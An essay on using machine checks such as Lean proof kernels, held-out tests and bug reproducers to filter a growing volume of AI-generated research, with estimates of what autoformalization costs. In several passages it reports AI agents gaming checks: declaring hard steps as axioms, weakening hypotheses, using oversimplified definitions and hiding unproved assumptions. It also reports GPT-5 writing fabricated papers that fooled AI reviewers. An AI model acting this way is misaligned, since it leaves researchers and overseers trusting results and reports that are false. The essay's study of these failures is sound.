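# Machine-checkable results as a filter for AI-generated research

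## What a machine check is

NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences, received 9,467 papers for its main track in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). AI's part in new work is easier to see in mathematics, because many authors now disclose it. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) examined preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. The share whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The mathematics figures count disclosures, so part of the rise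 may be due to authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use.

Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes journal editors inundated with AI-written papers. The number of expert readers has not grown to match. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, call the problem a production–verification asymmetry. AI has reduced the effort needed to produce a paper that looks sound much faster than the effort needed to check whether it is sound. Polished prose, tidy figures and full citations used to be a rough sign of care, but AI can now produce them easily.

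A machine check is a procedure that a computer runs to accept or reject a claim, with no expert judgment during the run. People still decide beforehand what to check and in what form, and they interpret the result afterwards. The run itself takes computing time rather than a specialist's time. If claims arrive twice as fast, a university can rent twice as many computers for the runs, but it can't double the number of people who understand algebraic geometry.

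### Finding and checking

The idea depends on checking an answer taking less work than finding it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn will fail 22 times, from 2 up to 79, before reaching 83, which divides it exactly 97 times. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows as the numbers get larger. For the product of two ten-digit primes, the same search takes at least fifty million divisions, while the check takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications using long multiplication. Faster factoring methods reduce the difference but don't eliminate it.

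The check works the same way whether the factors came from a lucky guess or a faulty program. Cryptographers call a short, easily checked object that establishes a claim a certificate. Freer and Subramanian (2026) apply this idea to mathematical proof in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes. They point out that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because confidence in the result depends only on the checker. This suits AI systems well, because a system that produces nine bad proofs for every good one wastes computing time but gets no false theorems past a sound checker.

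Not every claim has a certificate this simple. Showing that 8,053 is prime, for example, takes an argument rather than a pair of factors. No prime up to 89 divides it, and any composite number of that size would have a prime factor in that range. Most theorems are harder to certify because they cover infinitely many cases. Their certificate is a complete proof, which a computer can check only if somebody has written it in a form the computer can process.

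### Proofs, predictions and experiments

A proof assistant is software that lets people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and checks every step of each proof. The steps have to be far smaller than the ones mathematicians write for each other, so checking them requires no expertise. This is useful when a proof is too long for a referee to check easily. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a number theorist in France, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which Helfgott believed he had repaired, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a formally verified version arrived only in November 2026.

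Claims about the world need a different sort of check. Suppose a team claims its program can recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays. An organiser can keep back 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses, run the program on them, and have a script count the correct answers. These X-rays are a held-out test set, which means data that the organiser keeps from the people or systems under test and uses only to score them. Nobody has to understand how the program works, but somebody must set the passing mark in advance because the script only returns a number. That number also describes only a sample. A program that gets 920 of the 1,000 right will probably do about as well on further X-rays from the same source, but it could still be wrong about any one of them.

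A computer can also check a reported experiment by recomputing its results or rerunning it. Recomputing means deriving a reported number again from the saved outputs or data, which may take seconds. Rerunning means executing the experiment again from its code or description, which may take weeks on expensive hardware if it involved training a large model. Zong and Zhang distinguish further between running the released code, which establishes that the code produces certain outputs; recreating the result with substantially the same data and procedure, which tests the reported analysis; and using independently generated evidence, which tests whether the finding holds more widely. These distinctions matter because a bug in the released code will usually produce the same wrong number every time anyone runs it.

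Of these checks, only a proof covers every case of the claim. For example, the developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may access what, keep a model of the language in a proof assistant alongside the production code. Freer and Subramanian report that the model exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

What a failure means also depends on the kind of check. When a proof assistant rejects a proof, that proof is defective or incomplete, but the theorem may still be true. A poor score on a held-out test set is direct evidence against the claim that a program performs well on such data. A rerun that gives a different number is harder to interpret, because the original may be wrong or whoever reran it may have used a different software version or random seed. A filter that rejects everything that fails will therefore also reject some true results.

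### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians now use most, and most AI-written formal proofs are in it. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and older systems such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Mizar do a similar job. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* attributes Lean's wider adoption to its ease of use at scale and to the shared library that its users have built. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, adapted from the MIT notes:

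```
theorem and_swap (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and ∧ means "and". The first line is the formal statement, the theorem written in code: given h, a proof that p and q both hold, q and p both hold. The second line is the proof. It takes the right-hand part of h, which proves q, and the left-hand part, which proves p, and uses `And.intro` to join them in that order.

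To check this, Lean uses types, as many programming languages do. Those languages give every object a type, such as "whole number" or "list", and will not run a function on a list if the function expects a number. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. If `h.left` had come first, `And.intro` would have received a proof of p where the theorem requires a proof of q, and Lean would have rejected the proof because the types did not match. The same method works for many other kinds of statement. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every x is a function that takes any x and returns a proof for that x. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, which can be done mechanically.

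Few people write long proofs in such a bare style. Instead, they and AI systems use tactics, which are commands that run a small search and assemble the proof object if the search succeeds. The finished object then goes to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. A faulty tactic may build a faulty object, but the kernel should reject it, which is why Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* can state that the soundness of the system does not depend on its tactics being correct. The main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. Programmers outside the core project have written other kernels, and anyone can export a proof and check it with one of them on a different machine. A reader who doubts a million-line AI-written proof therefore has to trust only one fairly short program, or the agreement between two kernels.

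The kernel does not start from nothing. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three of them, in addition to the rules built into the kernel:

- Propositional extensionality: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so an author may put one in place of the other anywhere.
- Quotient soundness: when an author decides to count certain objects as the same, Lean treats them as equal from then on. One can build the whole numbers, negatives included, from pairs this way, with (a, b) standing for a − b. The pairs (5, 3) and (4, 2) then become the same number.
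- Choice: from any collection that has at least one member, an author may take a member without specifying which.

The axiom of choice is optional in Lean, but most mathematicians use it routinely, and so does the library. An author can also add new axioms, which is risky because a single false axiom can make every statement provable. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof depends on.

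That list also shows gaps. An author who has not yet proved a step can write `sorry` as a placeholder, and Lean will still check the rest of the file, with a warning. Teams routinely use it to lay out a large argument first and fill in the proofs later. Freer and Subramanian give an example from March 2026 involving the Noperthedron, a solid that disproves an old conjecture that any convex polyhedron can have a hole cut in it that a copy of the polyhedron can pass through. A team had formalized the continuous part of the argument, but a computation over about 18.7 million separate regions was still a `sorry`. Until someone fills such a gap, the theorem is conditional on the missing step, even if the kernel has accepted all the other code.

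Authors also rely on Mathlib, the shared Lean library of mathematics, which human experts review. In March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. Someone with a new result about prime numbers can take the definition of a prime and many known facts from Mathlib. The kernel checks that each borrowed theorem applies where the author uses it, so the author need not understand its proof. Mathlib still has gaps, and people working on recent research often have to write the missing definitions before they can state their theorem.

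### What "verified" can mean

When a researcher or a company announces that a result is verified, the word can run together three separate questions:

- Does the proof or computation go through?
- Does the thing checked mean what the authors claim in words?
- Does it matter?

A machine check tests only whether the steps of a proof or computation are valid. It does this extremely well for proofs, better than a referee who is tired after reading hundreds of pages.

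A formal statement is faithful if the code means the same thing as the authors' claim in words. Suppose a careless author defines a prime in Lean as any odd number greater than 1, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because there are infinitely many odd numbers. Only a reader who looks at the definition will notice that the theorem is about odd numbers rather than primes. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk and leave it to humans to check, since a kernel compares the proof with the formal statement, not with what the author meant. Real mismatches are usually subtler. For instance, Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a formula with division has a value even where a mathematician would call it undefined.

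Empirical claims have the same weakness, often to a greater degree. The pneumonia program's 92% applies only to the X-rays that the organiser happened to collect. A script that counts matching answers can't show that the program diagnoses pneumonia as well as a doctor, because that claim is about patients in other hospitals and with other scanners. Likewise, a rerun can confirm that one training method beat another by two points without testing the paper's explanation of why.

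A kernel's check has even less to do with significance, meaning how much a correct result matters to a field. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who edited a journal's special issue on proof assistants in 2023, observed in the Simons Foundation article that journals judge both whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. In Kontorovich's example, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but nobody would publish that. A program could produce millions of such sums, and a filter that tested only for correctness would let them all through to the reader.

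Zong and Zhang make a similar division into comprehension (what a paper claims and assumes), verification (whether evidence supports the claims) and valuation (whether the work is useful, and to whom). Their verification layer is broader than a machine check because it includes expert audits of a proof or a statistical method as well as running code. AI models make the division somewhat less clear, since a model can assess whether a formal statement is faithful, or even whether it is interesting. These assessments may be useful, but they are judgments with an error rate that somebody has to measure, and they don't provide the same kind of assurance as a kernel's acceptance.

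On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced hundreds of mathematical results, and about a third of them came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. Anyone can check those proofs by running a kernel on them. A mathematician still has to read the formal statements to find out what OpenAI's models proved, and to decide which results deserve a closer look. For the results without formal proofs, a mathematician also has to check the arguments.

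## When cheap checking lets a field absorb more results

A filter is worth having if most of what it accepts is right. That depends on the check, and also on what people submit. Let p be the share of submitted claims that are right, q the share of right claims that the check accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong claims that it lets through. The share of accepted claims that are right is then:

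```
pq / (pq + (1 − p)f)
```

The numerator counts the right claims that pass, and the denominator counts everything that passes.

Suppose AI systems send a field 1,000 claims, of which 50 are right, so p is 5%. If q is 90%, a check accepts 45 of the 50 right claims. If f is 20%, it also accepts 190 of the 950 wrong claims, so only 45 of the 235 accepted claims, about 19%, are right. If f is 0.01%, the check accepts about one wrong claim in every ten batches of this size, and about 99.8% of the accepted claims are right.

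The same 20% would be tolerable in a field where half of all submissions were right, because 82% of the accepted claims would then be right. Reviewers can therefore work as carefully as they always have and still accept mostly wrong claims, simply because cheap production has added so many wrong ones. To keep the accepted claims 90% right, with q still at 90%, f has to fall roughly in proportion:

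| Share of submitted claims that are right | Wrong claims for each right one | Highest f that keeps accepted claims 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.53% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.05% |

Resubmission adds to the problem. If f is 20% and the check's errors are independent across attempts, someone who submits ten variants of a wrong claim has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. If f is 0.01%, the chance is about 0.1%.

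A proof assistant's kernel can plausibly reach such a low rate for invalid proofs. But f covers all wrong claims, including those that come with a valid proof of a different statement. In *Causal Smith*, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) describe two such cases that Lean compiled, both from their own automated research system, which proves theorems about cause and effect. In one run, an AI agent declared the hard steps to be axioms. In another, the model changed a hypothesis, so the code proved a weaker statement than the paper claimed. If 1% of wrong claims got through in ways like these, f would be at least 1%, and the share of accepted claims that are right would drop from 99.8% to about 83%.

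### How many results experts can audit

Catching a changed hypothesis requires a statement audit, in which someone who knows the field reads the formal statement and decides whether it matches the claim in words. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, compare the rate of these audits with the rate at which AI can produce machine-checked claims. If each claim costs *g* to generate, a laboratory can produce budget/*g* claims a month. If a subfield's experts have *H* hours a month for auditing and each audit takes *a* hours, they can audit *H*/*a* claims a month.

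If a subfield's experts can spare 40 hours a month between them and each audit takes 8 hours, they can audit five claims a month. OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026 and reported that running its model cost under $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 each, a laboratory with $100,000 a month could produce 50 claims, leaving 45 unaudited every month and 540 after a year. If the cost halved, the laboratory could produce 100 claims a month, but the experts could still audit only five. Kallel and El Louadi point out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems its model failed to solve, so the cost per success may be higher.

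They expect neither a nor H to change much over the next few years. The formal statements in OpenAI's August release make up well under 1% of the code, but an auditor has to know the subject and read Lean fluently. Few people can do both, nobody pays them to audit, and the work takes time away from proving their own theorems. Machine checking also removes a safeguard. A referee who worked through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so would often notice if the theorem itself made no sense.

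Even so, a good check makes those five audits much more productive. If the experts draw five claims at random from the 235 that passed the check with f at 20%, about one will be right. With f at 0.01%, nearly all five will be right, and the experts won't have to go through the proofs. This gain is large, but it doesn't grow with volume. Once nearly all the claims that reach the experts are right, a better check can't raise the number of audited results above five a month.

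The argument is weakest where it treats the audit time a as fixed. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that authors use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, because an auditor has to examine every custom definition separately. That would shorten audits, but even halving them to 4 hours would allow only ten audits a month, and production can grow by much more than a factor of two. They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from two cases at one company, and that more mathematicians are learning to read formal code.

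The number of papers is already growing quickly. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on the mathematics lists of arXiv, the main preprint server, from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. The number of authors with at least ten submissions rose by 170%.

### Cheaper papers and volunteer reviewers

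H may also fall. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, presents an economic model of peer review in which cheaper research can eventually cause reviewers to offer less time. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine it. A paper with a larger scope costs more to produce and takes longer to review. AI lowers the cost of producing papers but not the cost of a reviewer's hour. Reviewers volunteer more time when the average hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

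A paper's scope helps the editor because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. Suppose a weak researcher would gain 10 units from the review that an ambitious paper receives, but writing such a paper would take 12 units of extra effort. Imitation isn't worthwhile until AI reduces that extra effort below 10, say to 4. The editor can respond by demanding even larger papers, but reviewers then have to read them. The alternative is to make the ambitious paper's review less attractive by giving strong work less scrutiny than it deserves and weak work more. Achim proves that keeping the original difference in rewards would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

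Beyond some level of technology, making research even easier to produce can't increase the amount that a fixed quantity of reviewing establishes, and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If that amount falls, reviewers offer less time, which lowers the total further. Under additional conditions, the decline continues indefinitely. Otherwise, it can level off once the editor stops trying to distinguish between researchers. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce reviewing time or verified knowledge.

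These are theorems about a model, and they do not predict when a decline would begin. The data on reviewers are also ambiguous. Achim cites industry figures in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so total acceptances probably did not fall. That looks more like demand for reviews outgrowing supply than like reviewers withdrawing.

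If machines can check results, we can no longer assume that reviewing never gets easier. Achim shows that better verification technology, such as automated checks of code and formal proofs, raises or leaves unchanged both verified knowledge and reviewing time. But this comparison holds the effort of producing research constant, so it does not establish that checks will improve fast enough to make up for papers becoming easier to produce.

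### Why a model's opinion is not a machine check

A journal could instead use an AI model to review every submission. Its reviewing capacity would also grow with spending. But unlike a proof checker's kernel, which ignores the prose, the model would judge the text, so whatever makes a bad paper persuasive to people may also work on the model.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested how easily this happens. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers with invented results and no real experiments. It used five tactics, including exaggerating the improvement over earlier methods and comparing the new method only with convenient rivals. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then scored the papers. To set two realistic passing marks, the team had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They set the higher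 mark so that about 32% of these submissions passed, matching the conference's acceptance rate. The lower mark was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

Papers that exaggerated their improvements, the most successful tactic, passed 67% of the time at the higher mark and 82% at the lower one. Papers with convenient comparisons, the least successful, passed 32% and 49% of the time. Tan and Syrgkanis cite the 82%, the highest of the rates, as a reason to use Lean rather than model reviewers. But even at the higher mark, the exaggerated papers passed about twice as often as real submissions.

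The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and passed the paper anyway. The o3 model raised integrity concerns about 38% of the exaggerated papers, then gave a third of those a passing score. When Jiang and colleagues explicitly told the reviewers to look for fabrication, the share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share that passed at the higher mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector, again o3, caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If real papers count as right and fabricated ones as wrong, q is 55% and f is 18%. With p at 5%, only about 14% of the papers it cleared would be right.

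These reviewers were 2025 models that read each paper once and could not run code. Newer models may do much better, but a journal would have to measure their error rates on the kind of papers it receives, and remeasure them as authors adapted.

AI reviewing is easier to trust when the model has to produce something that others can check. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes an example in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. The study then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity:

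| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Statement literally false, but its intent clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

A counterexample is a certificate, since one object that violates a theorem about all objects of its kind proves the theorem false. But the method can only reject papers, because one with no known counterexample may still contain a false theorem or a true one with a flawed proof. The real error rates may therefore be higher.

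Gehrunger thinks major errors probably dropped because authors run an AI check themselves and fix what it finds. If so, these checks are already raising p before anyone submits a paper. Alternatively, more of the recent papers may be partly AI-written, and models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. The later sample is also small. Its 1.46% is two papers, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about eight.

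### Bug reports that a computer can run

Software security is a test case outside mathematics. Someone who reports a bug can attach a reproducer, which is a script or program that triggers the bug. The software's maintainers, often volunteers, can run it instead of arguing about whether the bug exists.

Reproducers seem to help separate real bugs from false ones. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports whose authors had used AI to reproduce and test the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, after adjusting for the project, the date and several features of the report. For a report with a 50% chance of being valid, that would mean a rise to 69%. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference. These are correlations, and careful reporters may be more likely to test their claims.

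*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which a tool called ReproCue built working reproducers for 49 of 100 bugs that an AI code reviewer had reported. Maintainers replied to 35 of those 49 reports and confirmed 34, a very low rate of false alarms, although the other 14 received no reply. The 51 reports without reproducers may be false, or they may describe real bugs that ReproCue could not trigger, so rejecting every such report might discard many real bugs.

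Attached reproducers are not always sound. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of other reproducers. For instance, a script can make a program misbehave by using it in a way the documentation warns against, and a maintainer is needed to recognise this.

Security reports have improved in quality, but their number has kept growing. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. According to Liu and colleagues, curl stopped paying for security reports in January 2026, after the share that its maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen below 5%. By April the share was about 16%. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes in *The pressure* (2026) a change around March from worthless AI-written reports to "high quality chaos". In a passage quoted by Willison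 (2026), he put the rate of reports at double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Twice as many reports with three times the confirmation rate would mean roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from this. AI models were also improving, and the end of the payments removed a reason to send in guesses. Confirmed vulnerabilities still take work, because the maintainers have to agree on the severity of each one, fix the code and write a public advisory. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to rest. In October they were overloaded again, and began asking people to report less severe vulnerabilities in public, where outsiders could help to assess them. In the capacity model, this was an attempt to raise H. Across the projects that Liu and colleagues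 studied, the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026.

Many of the new reports describe behaviour that really occurs but hardly matters. Stenberg complains of AI models that combine curl's options in ways nobody is likely to use, then report the odd result as a vulnerability. A reproducer for such a report would still run. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 findings from an AI scan of the code. Only one was completely wrong, and three more were not bugs. The maintainers classed 36 of the other 41 as ordinary bugs and five as vulnerabilities, and they had to assess all 45 to find those five.

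## What it costs to turn a written proof into checked code

Formalization turns mathematical prose, which a computer can't run, into code that a proof assistant can check. Autoformalization is formalization done by AI systems. The price of formalization limits how much mathematics a kernel can filter. Rough estimates for a 20-page paper now range from about $100 to more than $100,000, depending mostly on how much of the background is already formalized.

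### From the page to the finished code

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-documented projects, which comes from Meta. About 30,000 AI agents formalized a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to study counting problems. Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that could edit files and run Lean by itself. Most of the book's content was not in Mathlib and the agents had no internet access, so they had little opportunity to copy existing code.

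The work starts with a list of targets. For this book, a model chose 340 definitions and theorems, leaving out lemmas used in only one proof. Counting finished targets measures progress better than counting lines of code, because agents can write a lot of code that nobody asked for. Some of Meta's agents tried to prove theorems that the book only mentions, including a formula for counting domino tilings, and began building a whole theory to support that formula.

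Whoever sets the targets also has to decide which results to accept without checking their proofs. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) let their system, Theo, declare results from earlier papers as axioms. They compare this to refereeing, since a referee rarely rechecks the proofs of results a paper cites. This greatly reduces the work, but the final theorem is then only as reliable as the cited results.

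The next step is to write the definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Mistakes here can waste a lot of work because so much other code depends on them. The hardest part of the combinatorics book was the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing entries in a table of numbers, which the book takes five pages to define. Agents working on different chapters wrote two definitions of it, and both were wrong. One ignored a condition about which entries to leave alone, and the other changed entries at the wrong end of a row. Other agents then proved the lemmas that happened to be true for the wrong definitions. Where a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but didn't trace the problem to the definitions.

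Theo tests each new definition before using it. The system lists familiar facts that should follow from the definition and tries to prove them, much as programmers write small tests for a function. A definition of distance, for instance, should imply that every point is at distance zero from itself. A failed proof suggests that the definition is wrong or awkward to use. A successful one is weaker evidence that the definition is right, since a wrong definition can still satisfy several familiar facts.

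The system then splits the main proof into lemmas. Theo proves the theorem from the lemmas before it proves the lemmas themselves. This order saves work because a true lemma can still be too weak for the proof that needs it, and this only becomes clear when someone tries to use it. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) likewise fixes all the statements before filling in the proofs. Theo accepts a proof only if the statement is unchanged, character for character, so that an agent can't make its task easier by proving something weaker.

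Proving is mostly trial and error. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington programming languages group UW PLSE, describes an agent formalizing a paper about how computers round numbers. The agent tended to write out a whole proof, including steps that failed, and then use Lean's error messages to repair the failures one by one.

In Meta's run, one reviewing agent then compared each statement with the book, while another checked the quality of the code. Work that passed both reviews joined a queue, and the system merged it only if the whole project still compiled. This queue became a bottleneck. By the time a piece of work reached the front, other agents had often changed the code it relied on.

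AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Meta's run used about 84 billion tokens, counting text again each time an agent reread it:

| Work | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First drafts of definitions and statements | Less than 0.01% |
| Proving assigned theorems | 30% |
| Resolving listed problems, including gaps in proofs | 54% |
| Reviewing | 6% |
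| Tracking progress and keeping the list of problems up to date | 10% |

About 20% of the tokens went to agents whose work the system merged. More than half went to agents that the team cut off when it restarted the run, mostly because of early technical problems.

### How long people took

The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and the referees could not certify all of it. In 2003 Hales started a project to formalize the proof, and he estimated that the work would take about 20 person-years. His team finished in 2014.

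A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years formalizing the odd order theorem, a major result about finite groups, and finished in 2012. About 250 pages of mathematics became roughly 40,000 lines of code, or four to five for each printed line. But the whole project came to about 150,000 lines, because the team also had to formalize much of the algebra the proof relied on.

People now have better tools and a much larger library, but formalizing a proof can still take them years. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The project's members had worked for two years when the startup Math, Inc. finished the formalization with an AI system called Gauss. Gauss then turned Viazovska's 24-dimensional proof into about 120,000 lines of Lean, starting from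 only the paper.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The project is funded from October 2024 to September 2029. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the project aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s in this period, and to assume those results for the time being.

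### What AI systems did in 2026

Meta's agents finished all 340 targets of the combinatorics book in a week, in about 130,000 lines of Lean. Gloeckle and colleagues put the cost at around $100,000, or $200 a page and $300 a target, which they consider comparable to or less than the salaries of a human team. The figure is an estimate because Anthropic charges much less for text that a model rereads from a cache, and the team did not log how often this happened. Without the discount, the run would have cost $430,000. The team checked key statements by hand, but not every statement, so some may still differ from the book.

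*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) applied a revised system and a newer model to 26 textbooks. The run used 183 billion tokens and produced about 484,000 lines of code. The team reported completing 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%. However, AI judges decided which targets counted as complete, and human experts inspected the results for only one book. Quanta Magazine, linking to a discussion among Lean users, later described the work as "riddled with errors".

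Rammal and colleagues had themselves reported one likely source of such errors. Agents sometimes replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with an oversimplified definition, which spoiled every theorem that used it. Stricter reviewing helped, but agents then put unproved assumptions in less obvious places. The 71% is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and dividing the run's cost by 2,855 would understate the cost per correct theorem. In slides from June, Meta (2026) listed among its next steps working with Lean experts on faithfulness and on preventing cheating.

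The next large run, from August 7 to 17, succeeded. Dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular result soon, but wrote none of the proof. Later checks of the whole proof found no gaps, and Quanta Magazine reports that experts concluded the formalization had worked.

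Better organization, as well as a better model, seems to have mattered. In several earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every theorem statement and the statements it depends on. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma after only arguing that a particular case held. Another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample before any agent had spent time on a proof.

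Anthropic did not publish the cost of its Fermat run, but the model wrote about six billion tokens. At the price of Meta's March run, about $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $150,000. Output made up 14% of Meta's estimated bill, and the rest was for text that the agents read. If the proportions were similar, the Fermat run would have cost about $1 million in total. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because Anthropic used an internal model and a different system.

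According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic researchers announced on November 9 that the same task now took 30 hours, almost nine times faster than in August. The cost may have fallen by less, since running more agents at once can shorten the time.

Also in November, the startup Axiom Math announced four formalizations in quick succession, and independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with them. One was the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 of the published papers.

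Such errors add work, because someone has to repair the argument as well as translate it. In a harder case, Theo found a counterexample to a lemma in a 2025 paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, so the published proof of an important bound did not work. The paper's theorems may still be true, but Theo could not find another proof of the bound, so it declared the bound an axiom and proved everything else.

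### The price of a 20-page paper

At Meta's March rate of $200 a page, a 20-page paper would cost $4,000 to formalize. That is about twice the $2,000 upper limit that OpenAI reported for running its model on one problem in August, so checking a result could cost more than finding it. But the March rate comes from one textbook and one early system, and newer projects suggest it can be far too high or far too low.

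This figure is too high for papers whose background is already available. Gloeckle and colleagues expected to cut their costs by a factor of three to ten without a better model, mainly by avoiding interrupted and unnecessary work. A 20-page paper would then cost between $400 and $1,300.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Theo on seven research papers, six in theoretical computer science or combinatorics and one in number theory and geometry, and experts checked the formal statements. At Anthropic's list prices, formalizing each paper would have cost between $438 and $4,527, with an average of $1,954. These costs cover only the main theorems and whatever their proofs need. Two of the proofs used only Lean's standard axioms, while the other five each assumed between one and three further results.

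The team actually paid about $1,200 for all seven, because it used monthly subscriptions rather than paying for each token. *Autoformalization Project Achieves 130,000 Lines of Topology in Two Weeks*, by PaulHoule, summarizes another project that used a subscription and spent about $100 on 130,000 lines of code, as many as Meta's March run. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because that project used a different proof assistant, Megalodon, and a standard textbook. These low prices depend on flat monthly fees, and might not last if thousands of researchers used their subscriptions this heavily.

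In *PAPER2LEAN*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization, averaging about 20 pages each. They used an average of 111 million tokens per paper, ranging from 11 million to 275 million. Meta's March run and Theo both cost around $1 per million tokens, counting text that the models reread. At that rate, formalizing an average paper from this set would cost about $110, although the team used a different model and may have counted tokens differently.

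This figure leaves out a lot of work. The token counts exclude the supporting library, which the team built first, partly by formalizing a textbook, and the final tidying of the proofs. Two experts then read each paper's formal statements and found that 21 of 494 items did not match the source.

The March rate is much too low when Mathlib lacks the background material. In the 26-textbook run, which used a single system, the real analysis book took about 3 million tokens per completed target, and most of its material was already in Mathlib. The book on Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries such as rotations, took about 613 million tokens per completed target, and the agents completed only 40% of its targets. Some completed targets in both books may be wrong, but errors are unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

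The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, with about 100,000 lines of code for each of the 129 pages in Andrew Wiles' original paper. Meta's March run needed about 260 lines a page, and the optimization papers about 270. Wiles could cite decades of earlier work, but the agents had to prove any results they used that weren't already in a library. At a total of $1 million, the cost would be about $8,000 a page.

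| Basis for the estimate | Cost of a 20-page paper | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization papers | About $110 | Whole paper, with the supporting library already built |
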